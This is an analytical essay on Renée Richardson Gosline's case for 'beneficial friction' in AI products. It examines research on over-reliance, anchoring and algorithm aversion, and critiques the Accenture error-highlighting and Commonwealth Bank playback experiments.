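# Renée Richardson Gosline's argument that "frictionless" AI design invites over-reliance

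## What friction is and why designers remove it

Renée Richardson Gosline is a behavioural scientist who teaches and does research at the MIT Sloan School of Management, where she is a senior lecturer. She heads the Human-First AI group at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. Her MIT Sloan faculty profile, *Renee Richardson Gosline*, also lists an earlier marketing career at LVMH Moët Hennessy and the advertising agency Leo Burnett, and a forthcoming book, *In Praise of Friction*.

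Gosline argues that companies design AI products to give people results with almost no effort. People tend to accept fluent answers they get this easily, and some of those answers are wrong. She says designers should therefore add a little effort back, at points they choose, so that people think before they act on the output. She calls this added effort "beneficial friction", which MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* defines as "cognitive and procedural speed bumps" deliberately added to a workflow. She does not object to convenience itself, and she also wants companies to remove obstacles that trap or mislead their customers.

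In design, friction is any step, delay or mental effort between a user and what the user wants to do. Unlocking a phone with a six-digit passcode, for example, takes a couple of seconds and a moment's attention. Face recognition takes almost no time or attention, and many owners stop noticing that the phone has a lock. In UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*, Gosline traces her interest in the subject to face recognition and to a smart monitor that listened for her baby's cries. She was a new mother with too much to do, and she noticed that the tools were changing how she behaved.

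Gosline worries about over-reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is wrong or without the checking that the stakes call for. By this definition, a tenant who signs a lease after reading only a chatbot's summary has over-relied on the chatbot, even if the summary is accurate.

One cause of over-reliance is automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less closely because it usually works. The standard cases are aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms. According to the newsletter Forward Future, people there lose vigilance once they are no longer actively engaged, and they are slow to recover when the system fails. Another cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, even when free to depart from it. A writer who starts with a chatbot's draft is therefore likely to end with something similar.

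Companies often respond to such worries by promising a "human in the loop", meaning that a person reviews or decides on what an AI system produces. Complacency makes that review less reliable. A reviewer who approves two hundred items in a morning, nearly all of them fine, is formally in the loop but may be reading very little.

Gosline borrows two labels from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to describe what such a reviewer has stopped doing. System 1 is fast, intuitive thinking, enough to answer two plus two. System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking, which most people need for 17 times 24. Wladawsky-Berger (2024), in a blog post on Gosline's keynote at an MIT conference that year, quotes her as saying that with AI "sometimes it's useful for us to engage System 2". On this view, a smooth interface leaves people in System 1, and a well-placed interruption can move them out of it.

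### The case for seamless design

Seamless, or frictionless, design removes as many steps and decisions as possible. Its advocates had worked out their reasons well before chatbots existed. Roger Dooley, a marketing author and consultant, set them out in *Friction* (2019), using Amazon's one-click ordering, the ride-hailing company Lyft, and Netflix's automatic start of the next episode as models. According to the publisher's summary, the book defines friction as the *unnecessary* expenditure of time, effort or money. Under that definition, nobody can have a reason to keep it. Gosline uses the term for a force that is neither good nor bad, so some of her disagreement with the marketers is about vocabulary.

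Dooley made a behavioural argument for removing friction in May 2019 on his own show, The Brainfluence Podcast. He starts from a model by the Stanford researcher BJ Fogg, in which a person acts only when motivation, a prompt and ability are all present. Ability roughly means that the action is not too difficult. An online shop that wants more sales can work on any of these. It can raise motivation with a discount or free shipping, and reach more people with search advertising, but it has to keep paying for them. Simplifying the checkout costs comparatively little and keeps working. Dooley adds that tiny changes in effort can have visible effects, and mentions research in which moving a dish of M&Ms a few feet away changed how many of them people ate.

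Dooley also cites some large numbers, which are less persuasive than his reasoning. One is a Business Insider estimate that shoppers abandon $4.6 trillion of goods a year in online carts, more than twice what they buy online. But people also fill carts to compare prices or keep a list for later, so much of that sum would probably never have become sales. Another is that 96% of customers who had a high-effort experience reported being disloyal, against 9% of those who had a low-effort one. The high-effort customers may well have had worse problems to begin with, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the number of steps. Both objections are compatible with a more modest claim, that extra steps lose some customers and a business may never hear why. In Duct Tape Marketing's *Transcript of How Reducing Friction Increases Revenue*, Dooley says that customers often cannot put into words that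 there is a problem.

Steps also tire people. According to Wladawsky-Berger, Gosline acknowledges that the many decisions we make on an ordinary day, and the annoyances that come with them, affect our judgement. This complicates a simple reading of her position. If attention is limited, a designer who removes ten trivial decisions may leave the user more attention for the next one, and adding a prompt uses some of that attention.

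Difficult products also shut some people out altogether, so ease of use is a large part of how a useful tool reaches people who are not experts. Dooley gives the example of home internet routers. To set one up, owners had to type an IP address into a browser and get through several screens of jargon about MAC addresses and encryption standards. Buyers who could not finish often gave the router a bad rating or returned it, even when nothing was wrong with it. An engineer named Rammohan Malasani put a small touchscreen with a few plain instructions on the side of the router, and his company went on to sell hundreds of thousands of them. A chatbot that accepts ordinary sentences does something similar for people who cannot write code.

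The case for removing friction is even stronger in public services. Needless steps that keep people from something they want or are entitled to are usually called "sludge". Examples include a form that requires the same document twice or an office that takes applications only in person. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulation from 2009 to 2012, used the word as the title of his 2021 book on harmful bureaucratic friction, according to You On AI's *Cass Sunstein*. Giving up on a benefits claim means going without income, which is more serious than abandoning an online purchase, and those with the least time or help are likely to give up first. Gosline accepts this, and in her 2022 article for the *Harvard Business Review* she named healthcare systems, voter registration and tax codes as places where removing friction does good.

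Sludge builds up inside companies too. Dooley describes a General Electric worker who handled sharp metal and needed new gloves once a week. To get them, he had to walk to another building, fill out a form, find a supervisor to approve it, and bring it back to the tool crib, which could take two hours. Managers eventually put a box of gloves beside his machine. AI can help with some of this. In *Can ‘friction maxxing’ help your organization?*, an interview on the website of the software vendor Freshworks, the organisational researcher Bob Sutton says AI is perfect for sifting old support tickets and patchy documentation, but he wants human judgement within easy reach for complicated cases and upset customers.

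Dooley stretches the point furthest when he attributes part of the gap between China's and India's economies to Indian licensing rules. He concedes that the two countries differ in many other ways, and we can't tell from the size of the gap how much of it the rules caused.

Gosline told UNSW BusinessThink that our culture equates friction with pain and treats its removal as progress, and that "that assumption hasn't been proven". Whether she is right depends on how we measure success. Dooley counts completed actions: the purchase, the working router, the gloves. That is a fair measure for someone who already knows what they want. But we learn little from it about whether they wanted the right thing or acted on true information, and people face those questions when an AI system gives them an answer.

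### From the checkout page to the agent

Online retail made removing friction a rule. According to Dooley, Jeff Bezos was already talking about frictionless shopping in 1997, and one-click ordering followed. The idea spread through people as well as products. Bill Price, whom Amazon hired in 1999 as its first worldwide vice-president of customer service, later wrote a book with David Jaffe that The Marketing Book Podcast lists as *The Frictionless Organization*. In *Can Friction Improve Your Customers' Experiences?*, Bertini, Aparicio and Aydinli (2024) report that the slogan "Friction kills the customer experience!" is conventional wisdom among businesses, but they argue that slowing a purchase down can leave buyers more satisfied.

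Gosline (2022), in *Why AI Customer Journeys Need More Friction*, observed that marketers used "friction" as a synonym for "pain point" and that many firms had made AI their usual tool for removing it. She added that Covid-19 had sped up this change by creating demand for contactless service. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction*, write that seamless design has long been a dominant trend in both applied behavioural science and AI.

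Chatbots began to change the kind of step that designers removed. One-click ordering spared customers from typing an address and a card number, and skipping that step does not harm their judgement. A chatbot spares users from searching, reading several pages and often writing. Andrew Heiss, who teaches at Georgia State University, lists jobs that are now "a prompt away", such as a poster, slides for stakeholders, a software package or an answer to a problem set. In *Friction Worth Keeping*, Heiss (2026) welcomes the loss of effort that was merely frustrating, but holds that some of the effort taught people how to do the work.

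AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, remove still more friction. In September 2025 OpenAI added Instant Checkout to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) told shoppers "it's seamless: go from chat to checkout in just a few taps". Fortune (2025) contrasted it with the old routine of search, scroll, cart and checkout, and called it a kind of holy grail for consumers who want to get from idea to purchase in seconds. A year later the company launched "dots", personal agents that keep working after the user has closed the chat. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes the launch claim that a dot brings finished work "sometimes before you even think to ask", which would remove even the step of making a request.

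However, fewer steps did not guarantee more customers. OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout in March 2026, after what Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) called lackluster results. In a survey that month by the research firm Forrester, regular users of AI answer engines in the United States, Britain and Canada said that completing a purchase was what they did least there. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* attributes this to the emotions involved in completing an order, when a seller can easily lose the customer's patience or trust. An extra step may sometimes help keep that trust, even if it tries the customer's patience.

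OpenAI's next attempt, ChatGPT Wallet, adds a step in which the buyer approves each purchase. The company opened it to some US subscribers in November 2026. If someone asks for running shoes for under $100, one of OpenAI's own sample requests, the agent finds the shoes and prepares the order. The buyer sees the item, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a stand-in card number for the agent to pay with only after this approval. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the check on every purchase as a selling point.

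The seamless version of the same errand is not far off. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that OpenAI expects users in time to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, category or period. The buyer might allow $100 a month for sports gear and hear nothing more until a parcel arrives. If the agent has chosen the wrong width, or a pair that the shop will not take back, this buyer finds out on delivery, while the buyer using the slower version has a chance to notice before paying. But the slower version adds a few seconds to every order, including those the agent got right.

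Even the slower version requires little thought. A face scan confirms who is approving the purchase, but the buyer can pass it without having looked at the shoes. To make the buyer think, a designer would have to add something such as a "no returns" notice beside the price and a second request for the size.

### Deliberate friction before Gosline

Computers have used steps like Wallet's approval screen for decades. They show a confirmation dialog before permanently deleting files and a warning when someone tries to close a document without saving it. Even Dooley, who dislikes needless security procedures, told his listeners that a username and password are "necessary and important" on a bank's website, and he allowed that a business might occasionally use friction.

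The phrase "good friction" is also older than Gosline's 2022 article. Forrester's *Harness Friction In Customer Journeys To Drive Emotional Engagement*, published ahead of a 2021 conference, defines it as extra time, steps, engagement or information in the short term that leads to a desirable outcome for the customer, the company or both. It describes a customer who accidentally bought six figures' worth of data because the checkout was so easy that it left no time to pause. It also gives a rough rule for how much friction to use. Ordering a pizza through Amazon's voice assistant needs very little, buyers of airline tickets will want to review and confirm the details, and an expensive purchase or a request for sensitive information needs more. Forrester advised companies to distinguish good friction from bad and adjust the amount by testing, which is close to what Gosline recommended a year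 later. Smashing Magazine's *Using Friction As A Feature In Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023) similarly tells designers to slow a process down where the rewards of streamlining it do not outweigh the risk.

The idea that some friction is useful predates Gosline, whose contribution is to apply it to AI. A deletion warning protects people from slips, such as pressing the wrong key or forgetting what was in the folder, and they can answer it because they know what they meant to do. Forrester's extra steps are meant largely to win customers' trust, and with it their repeat business. Someone reading a chatbot's answer has usually made no slip and may already trust the system. They have to work out whether the answer is true, which they can't do just by knowing what they intended.

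## Gosline's argument and where she has made it

Gosline argues that people fail to check an AI's answer partly because it arrives so fast. Stackpole, in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, quotes her as saying that AI tools turn drawn-out System 2 processes such as writing and editing into System 1 processes that are "super-fast and intuitive". Writing a company profile, for example, used to take an afternoon of reading and redrafting, which gave the writer time to notice mistakes. With AI, the writer gets a draft in seconds and skips that work.

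But a writer who saves three hours on a draft could spend one of them checking it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has some data on whether people do. The news site The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index* that the company analysed nearly 10,000 anonymised conversations from January 2026. In about one in eight, Claude produced something like a document, code or a small app. Users in those conversations gave more precise instructions at the start, but they were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

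This fits Gosline's account, though the differences amount to a few conversations in every hundred. Anthropic also could not see what people did outside the chat, where a programmer, for example, may have run the code and checked it thoroughly. Users refined the result in 85.7% of all conversations, so they usually did more than take the first answer.

Gosline also argues that people anchor on what the AI gives them. She told UNSW BusinessThink that about 60 to 80% of their final work mirrors the AI's suggestion. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Want Better GenAI Results?*, her research indicates that this happens even when people know errors are likely.

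The percentage alone does not show that anchoring does harm, because it does not show which parts of the draft people kept. If nine-tenths of a draft is right, an editor who keeps 80% of it may have done a better job than one who keeps 60%, including the false sentence. In Gosline's more recent work, people often produced better and more accurate results when the AI's input came first, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *2026 Annual Conference Report* (2026). She theorises that they shift into "editor mode". People may well anchor on a draft and still produce better work than they would have without it.

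She also argues that people overrate their ability to spot errors, citing an experiment with the consulting firm Accenture in which highlighted text helped people catch mistakes. Stackpole quotes her as saying that these people were no more likely to report that the highlights had made them more accurate, which to her "suggests an overconfidence bias". That inference seems a bit hasty, because people could fail to notice that the highlights helped and still have a fair idea of how accurate they were. It would be more direct to ask people how many errors they thought they had missed and compare their answers with the actual number.

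Gosline argues that people come to over-rely on AI because they get used to how easy it makes their tasks. Even people with moderate views of AI "find themselves over-relying all the time," she says in CommBank (2026), the newsroom of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. She told UNSW BusinessThink that people who stop making the effort lose the "mental muscle" they need for situations outside an AI's training data. Mansoor, in *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds*, reports some evidence for this from MIT researchers, who tracked 67 people for four weeks and quizzed them on whether pairs of news headlines and images were real. They found that chatbots can help people detect fake news, but that relying on them too much can weaken people's own critical thinking. The study was small and short, so it is weak evidence of how AI use would affect a junior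 analyst over five years.

Gosline concludes that telling individuals to be careful will not work. "Beware of individual-level solutions for structural problems," she says in Stackpole's article, and she wants companies to build checks into the tool or the business process. A McKinsey survey cited in Accounting Today's *Humans* gives her some support. Only 27% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said that employees review all AI-generated content before use, and about as many said that their organisations check a fifth of it or less.

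However, a built-in check won't necessarily succeed where advice has failed, because people can click through a prompt as easily as they can ignore a memo. Whether they do has to be tested, and her conclusion depends more on the answer than on any of the psychology she uses to support it.

### How this differs from automation complacency

Gosline's own terms are over-reliance, anchoring, overconfidence and habituation, though much of this sounds like automation complacency. The introduction to her *MIT Sloan Management Review* video warns, in the magazine's words rather than hers, of workers "becoming complacent about mistakes".

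The difference matters because complacency and anchoring have different causes. In a 2010 review of research on automation, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. For example, a pilot who has to answer the radio may stop watching an autopilot that has worked well for a hundred flights. Anchoring requires neither competing tasks nor previous experience with the system. Someone using a chatbot for the first time, with nothing else to do, can still stick too closely to its first draft. A lighter workload might therefore reduce complacency without reducing anchoring.

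Gosline's remarks about habit come closest to describing complacency, because both take time and repeated success to form. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review also supports her view of individual remedies. They found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself.

Work by Haiwen Li, a doctoral student at MIT Sloan, suggests that people do not start out trusting AI too much. In an experiment, Li and colleagues showed nearly 5,000 US adults identical search answers, labelled as either AI-generated or ordinary Google snippets. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, people trusted the same information less when they thought it came from AI, especially if they had less education or little experience with AI. But once people trusted AI, they tended to keep trusting it even after it was shown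 to have made errors. Citations also raised trust, whether or not they were accurate.

Li's results fit a version of Gosline's argument in which over-reliance grows with use. They also support her preference for changing the product, because people became better at discounting wrong answers when the researchers marked low-confidence answers with a colour.

### Good friction, bad friction and the friction audit

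Gosline often explains friction with an analogy from physics. In Wladawsky-Berger's account of her 2024 keynote, a runner without friction would slide all over the place, while the right amount lets the runner accelerate and change direction. The analogy is a good argument against the view that less friction is always better, but designers can't use it to decide how much to add or where.

Her distinction between good and bad friction is more useful. Good friction gives people more control over a choice, for instance by showing them how a company will use their data before they agree to it, while bad friction takes control away. Her main example of bad friction is what she calls a digital lobster trap, which is easy to enter and hard to leave. MIT Sloan Executive Education cites WhatsApp, which became nearly impossible to use for people who did not accept its new terms. Companies can look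 for such traps by comparing how hard it is to join with how hard it is to quit. A meal-kit service that lets customers join in one tap but makes them phone to cancel would be one.

This comparison works well for subscriptions but less well for AI output, where there is usually nothing to quit. If an office tool asks employees to write a sentence before they accept its recommendation, they might make better decisions, or they might just type "looks fine" every time. The company would have to measure whether decisions improve.

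Gosline's method for doing this is the "friction audit". A company examines the points where people interact with AI, looks for places where harm could occur, considers what adding or removing a step would change, and then tests the change. A bank that uses AI to sort loan applications might find that applicants must submit the same payslip twice, and drop the second request. It might also find that loan officers reject applicants within seconds of seeing a low score. It could then ask officers to give a reason for each rejection, and compare their errors and working time with those of colleagues who were not asked.

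Accenture does something similar with its own projects. Stackpole reports that anyone starting an AI project there must answer four questions about the project's risk, and that riskier projects automatically get more oversight.

Gosline also recommends "acts of inconvenience" to both companies and individuals. In her 2022 article for the *Harvard Business Review*, she advised companies to preserve customers' consent, ask whether AI should be doing a job at all, and put "kinks" in processes they had automated. paradoxig's blog post *AI and Frictionless Fever. Human Tech?* quotes her telling the audience at a talk that year to "get up instead of having the surveillance tool do it for you". In 2026 she again encouraged people to practise such acts to engage their curiosity. Her advice to individuals is in tension with her warning about individual-level solutions, though people whose employers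 have not redesigned anything may have no other option.

Gosline says one of the most important places to add friction is the moment when people write a prompt. Stackpole quotes her as wanting users to think deliberately about "what they're trying to accomplish and what they're using the output for". She told UNSW BusinessThink that designers have to step in before the output or immediately after it, when people are most receptive to thinking critically. A question before the output can get people to decide what they want before a draft influences them, but mistakes can only be highlighted once the text exists. Her team has also built systems in which one AI checks another's work and suggests that the user take a second look.

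None of these steps will keep working indefinitely. "Humans acclimate quickly," Gosline warned in the same interview, and she advised organisations to adapt their friction points over time. A short trial can't show how long a prompt will remain effective, because people who read it carefully at first may ignore it months later. A company that keeps changing its prompts will also have to keep testing them.

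### From customer consent to critical thinking

Gosline made a version of this argument a year before ChatGPT came out. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Renée Richardson Gosline Examines Human-AI Interaction* (2021), she said in a webinar at the Yale School of Management that adding friction could help minimise harm in customer experiences. She was then mostly concerned with algorithms that recommend things to people or make decisions about them.

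Gosline took the argument to a larger audience at the SXSW festival, in a session called "In Praise of Friction", which the festival's online schedule dates to 17 March 2022. According to paradoxig's account, she described a "frictionless fever" among executives who were buying AI systems they did not understand. She argued that these systems learn from biased historical data, but that their users often assume the systems are neutral. Gosline, a daughter of Caribbean migrants and the first in her family to go to college, said that no algorithm would have predicted her career. "I question the algorithm because it would have questioned me!" she told the audience.

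At SXSW she also described an experiment on blame. Her team asked people to judge a man called Jerry, who made the same decision alone, after consulting a colleague, or with input from an algorithm, depending on the version of the story. People held him less accountable when he had used the algorithm. If that holds outside the laboratory, a manager who uses AI recommendations on whom to hire or lend to may escape some of the blame for an unfair result, and so has less reason to check the recommendations.

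Gosline's *Harvard Business Review* article, published on 9 June 2022, emphasises consent and "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate customers. She made a related commercial case at the BRITE '22 conference. According to Columbia Business School's *In Praise of Friction for AI Customer Experiences* (2022), she said firms disciplined enough not to extract as much data as possible would be best placed to build trust and loyalty. She also suggested sending an AI's insights through employees who could criticise or improve them, which is closer to her current argument.

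OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Gosline turned her attention to the people who use AI output in their work. In 2024 she and six co-authors published *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, an article about the Accenture experiment, in *MIT Sloan Management Review* (Chakraborty, Connolly and colleagues, 2024). They warn that easy-to-use interfaces such as ChatGPT's can present errors confidently and give users no sign of the system's limitations. One of her main points in her keynote at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's conference that year was that friction can improve accuracy without taking more time.

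By late 2025 she was talking about thinking in general. She gave the interview to UNSW BusinessThink at the World Business Forum, held in Sydney on 11 and 12 November 2025, according to WOBI's *Breakout Stages* (2025). That week Mashable's *ChatGPT dependency* (2025) included her advice to people who rely on chatbots for opinions or company. She recommended that they form their own view first, and said that the give-and-take of human relationships offers a richer life than a chatbot can. She compared a frictionless chatbot to a slide, which may be fun to ride but can end in a crash landing without guardrails.

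Gosline returned to the MIT conference in April 2026 with a talk on critical thinking and on playback, a prompt she had tested with Commonwealth Bank. That July the bank reported that she had presented her findings to more than 1,200 of its employees.

"Friction" now covers at least two problems. In 2022 Gosline was mainly defending customers, who might not know what a company's algorithm was doing with their data or deciding about them. Since 2024 she has mainly been trying to help workers catch mistakes in text or advice they asked for. Both groups may benefit from a pause, but evidence about one doesn't carry over to the other. An experiment in which highlights help consultants find errors is very weak evidence that a longer consent screen protects shoppers.

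Gosline's book, *In Praise of Friction*, has taken longer than she planned. Her biography on the 2022 SXSW schedule listed it as "MIT Press, 2022". In October 2025, Stern Strategy Group, which represents her as a speaker, still described it as forthcoming, as did her MIT Sloan profile in April 2026. So far she has made the argument mainly in articles, talks and interviews, which may be one reason her terms shift between "good", "positive", "targeted" and "beneficial" friction.

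### Refusing AI is also a mistake

Gosline does not want people to avoid AI. She told the Commonwealth Bank audience that sceptics "may be missing out on some of the value" of these tools, and that others treat AI as a panacea. She has studied both tendencies with Yunhao Zhang, who co-wrote the *MIT Sloan Management Review* article with her.

They started from a well-known finding about forecasting. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed in *Algorithm Aversion* that people are especially likely to avoid an algorithm after watching it perform, even if they have just seen it beat a human forecaster. People lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

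Zhang and Gosline (2022), in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, tested the limits of this effect. They asked people to choose between an AI and a human forecaster for statistical predictions, and varied the size of the past errors people saw. The aversion disappeared as the AI's error got smaller or the human's got larger. People in these experiments were therefore responding reasonably to how wrong the AI had been, rather than rejecting AI on principle.

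In *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, Lin examined 221,000 decisions about insulin doses made outside the laboratory to test whether people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in themselves, and found the opposite. The patients used the algorithm repeatedly for a real task, so they may have had better reasons to forgive an occasional mistake than someone choosing a forecaster in an experiment.

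In a 2023 working paper, Zhang and Gosline also studied how people judge persuasive writing. They compared work by human professionals, work by GPT-4, and two kinds of joint work, one in which the person produced the final version and one in which the AI did. According to MIT Sloan, one group of evaluators knew nothing about how the content was made, another knew only that there were four methods, and a third knew which method had produced each piece. This let the researchers separate opinions of the writing from opinions of its source. Gosline told UNSW BusinessThink that, in one of her experiments, people who knew that humans had been involved rated the results higher for quality and persuasiveness.

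Gosline's group has more recently studied the effect of how often an AI agrees with its user. In early results reported by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Zezhen He found that people were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation when the model disagreed with them more often. A more agreeable model could make them overconfident in their own view. Disagreement may therefore act as friction, but the finding is only that people were more likely to change their minds, possibly for the worse.

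If both trusting and refusing AI can be mistakes, it matters which choice a tool asks people to explain. A tool that asks only when they follow the AI makes following it slightly more work than ignoring it, which may help an employee who accepts everything. But a sceptic about to reject a correct recommendation would never see the question, and might need to be asked why they are rejecting it.

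## The experiments with Accenture and Commonwealth Bank

Gosline has tested built-in checks with two large employers. With Accenture, she and her co-authors highlighted likely mistakes in text from ChatGPT. With Commonwealth Bank of Australia, her team tried playback, which prompts people to say why they are following an AI recommendation before they act on it. The Accenture team has published its main results, but little is public about the bank experiments beyond their conclusions.

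### Marking errors for Accenture's researchers

According to *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024), a commentary by Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, the participants were 140 of the firm's own research professionals. Each had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, a familiar task for them. The researchers gave them ChatGPT's output and the prompts behind it, and told them to use as much or as little of the output as they liked. They could also consult and cite any other source.

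Gosline and colleagues assigned the participants at random to one of three versions of the text. The control group saw plain text, as in ordinary ChatGPT. The "full friction" group saw three colours:

- Purple marked terms that matched the prompt, internal databases and public sources, and so were probably correct.
- Orange marked statements that might be untrue, which the writer should consider removing or replacing.
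- Blue marked things in the prompt that ChatGPT had left out, listed below the text.

The "medium friction" group saw only the orange and blue highlights. Suppose the prompt was a request for a retailer's head office, revenue and main rivals. Both groups with highlights would see a doubtful revenue figure in orange and, if ChatGPT had left out the rivals, a blue note marking the omission. Only the full-friction group would also see the correct head office in purple.

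The clearest results concern omissions:

| Version of the text | Colours | Omissions found, out of 100 | Omissions missed, out of 100 | Extra time compared with plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 17 | 83 | n/a |
| Medium friction | Orange, blue | 54 | 46 | No statistically significant difference |
| Full friction | Purple, orange, blue | 48 | 52 | 43% in the first task, 61% in the second |

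The highlights roughly tripled the number of omissions that people found, but people still missed about half of the omissions with a list of them in front of them. Gosline and colleagues do not explain what counted as finding an omission. If they counted only items that reached the final summary, writers may have noticed some of the 46 or 52 and chosen to leave them out.

The results for false statements are harder to interpret because the article does not give the number of errors that any group missed. It says that the control group missed 31% more than the groups with highlights in the first task and 10% more in the second. If people with highlights missed 10 of every 100 errors in the first task, the control group missed about 13, and the highlights would have helped people catch three more. If people with highlights missed 40, the control group missed about 52, a difference of twelve.

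The gap also shrank by about two-thirds between the tasks. The second profile may have contained errors that were easier to spot, or the control group may have become more careful with practice. People may also have begun to pay less attention to the colours, which would fit Gosline's warning about acclimatising. Two tasks are too few to tell which of these happened.

Participants' opinions of themselves and of the tools barely changed. The three groups gave almost the same answers when asked whether they were now more aware of the types of errors to look for. Gosline and colleagues take this as a sign of possible overconfidence, but the question was about types of errors, and someone can know that ChatGPT invents revenue figures and still overlook one.

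The highlights had no significant effect on people's stated trust in AI tools or their willingness to use them. This result is good news for companies worried that warnings will scare employees off, but it gives less support to the article's suggestion that highlights could help users "calibrate their trust". People may still have trusted particular passages less without changing their general view of the tools.

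The final summaries were 60% to 80% similar to ChatGPT's text, as measured by software that compares wording. Gosline's figure for anchoring comes from this result. But two summaries of the same company will share many names, numbers and stock phrases even if neither writer uses ChatGPT, and the article includes no score for summaries written without it. MIT Sloan later described the result as participants' "willingness to use up to 80% of a model's output", but the similarity score doesn't measure how much of the output they used. A writer could copy a fifth of a long draft and produce a short summary that matches it almost word for word.

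Gosline and colleagues also conclude from the similarity that people should write their prompts thoughtfully, because the output can shape the final text. The experiment did not test this advice, because the participants did not write the prompts.

### Did the highlights add friction or information?

The experiment is decent evidence that highlights help people find mistakes, but much weaker evidence that they help by adding friction. The researchers hoped the colours would interrupt people and move them into System 2 thinking, but the colours also showed people where to look. A spellchecker's red underlines do the same, and most of us would say they save effort. Someone checking a profile with orange marks can start with the four or five marked sentences instead of having to question every one.

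The omission results fit this second explanation better. If extra time and effort explained the results, the full-friction group should have found the most omissions. It spent much longer on the work than the control group, yet it found slightly fewer omissions than the medium-friction group. The full-friction and medium-friction groups had the same kind of blue list and did about equally well. In their abstract, Gosline and colleagues write that the labels can "direct users' attention to content that should be given closer inspection".

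Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving one group the highlights and making another group wait thirty seconds, with a general reminder to check the text. The second group would get friction without any clue about where the mistakes were. If it caught as many errors as the first, slowing down would explain the improvement.

The Accenture design did include part of such a test. The researchers planted some errors and deliberately left them unhighlighted. If the colours made people more alert in general, the groups with highlights should have caught more of these errors than the control group. If the colours only directed attention, those groups should have caught no more, and perhaps fewer if they assumed that unmarked text was safe. But Gosline and colleagues report no separate result for these errors, which would have been the most direct evidence on Gosline's theory.

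Some later accounts of the experiment differ from its published design. UNSW BusinessThink, apparently describing the same study, reports that some participants "encountered small delays or prompts encouraging review", but the design had neither. That description makes the experiment sound more like a test of slowing down than it was. Stackpole writes that the researchers asked participants to use generative AI to create the summaries, but the participants received text that ChatGPT had already written.

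### False alarms

The highlights may also have been better than a real product's would be. Accenture's Dock innovation centre developed the tool, but participants were told that it was hypothetical and that the firm might build it one day. The researchers made the highlights using both software and human work. A finished version would have to check every statement automatically against a trusted source, and would sometimes be wrong.

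Even a fairly good detector can produce many false alarms. Suppose a profile contains 100 factual statements, 10 of them false. The detector marks 8 of the false statements in orange, but it also marks 9 of the 90 true ones, so 9 of the 17 orange statements are correct. After checking a few of those, many people would stop taking the colour seriously, and some would delete true statements because the tool had marked them.

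Researchers writing in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, found that chess players performed worse after following AI signals that told them what to do, even though the recommendations were highly accurate. They warn that such signals are riskier when the underlying data are incomplete or noisy. Accenture's orange marks were partly signals of this kind, since they suggested removing or replacing a statement as well as checking it. We can infer little from the experiment about how people would respond to a tool that was often wrong.

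### The cost in time

Gosline told UNSW BusinessThink that people caught more errors "without meaningfully increasing task time". This is a stronger claim than the published finding that the medium-friction group's extra time was not statistically significant. A real difference can fail to reach significance if the groups are small or task times vary a lot, and both were probably true here.

If the 140 participants were split evenly, each group had about 47 people. They did the work within a period of nearly three days, so some probably took far longer than others. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely their times varied, was half the average time, the medium-friction group would have had to be about 20% slower than the control group for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard. On a one-hour task, the researchers could easily have missed a real delay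 of ten minutes. The article does not give the average times, so readers cannot tell how large the difference was.

The full-friction group took significantly longer. Gosline and colleagues considered the trade-off acceptable because each summary usually took one to two hours without AI. Whether they are right depends on how long the control group took, which they don't report. If that group took 40 minutes, full highlighting raised the time to about 57 minutes in the first task and 64 in the second. A fast writer might have finished as quickly without ChatGPT.

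### Playback at Commonwealth Bank

Playback is a better test of Gosline's idea because the prompt gives no clue about where a mistake might be, so any improvement in decisions has to come from the user's own thinking. For example, a banker whose AI tool recommended refusing a customer an overdraft would have to type a reason for following the recommendation before the refusal went through. A banker who could think of no reason except the recommendation itself might go back and look at the customer's accounts.

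In its report on the April 2026 conference, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy writes that Gosline's team ran live field experiments with the bank and found that playbacks reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy "without significantly increasing time on task". MIT Sloan's *5 things to consider when working with AI* repeated these claims that June, and its summary also gave no figures. The bank's account of Gosline's talk to its staff in July describes the idea of beneficial friction but gives no experimental results.

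No numbers from these experiments appear to be public. Neither MIT nor the bank seems to have published a paper, or said how many people took part, what they were deciding, how long the experiments lasted or what the comparison group did. The conference report's link to the research behind Gosline's talk leads to the Accenture article, which does not mention playback.

The only figure given alongside the playback result also comes from Accenture. In the conference report's opening letter, Albert Scerbo, the initiative's associate director, writes that people "anchor to AI recommendations 60% to 80% of the time", then describes the playback finding. That range is the similarity score from the Accenture summaries, where nobody had a series of recommendations to accept or reject, but a reader could easily take it for a measure of how often bank employees followed the AI.

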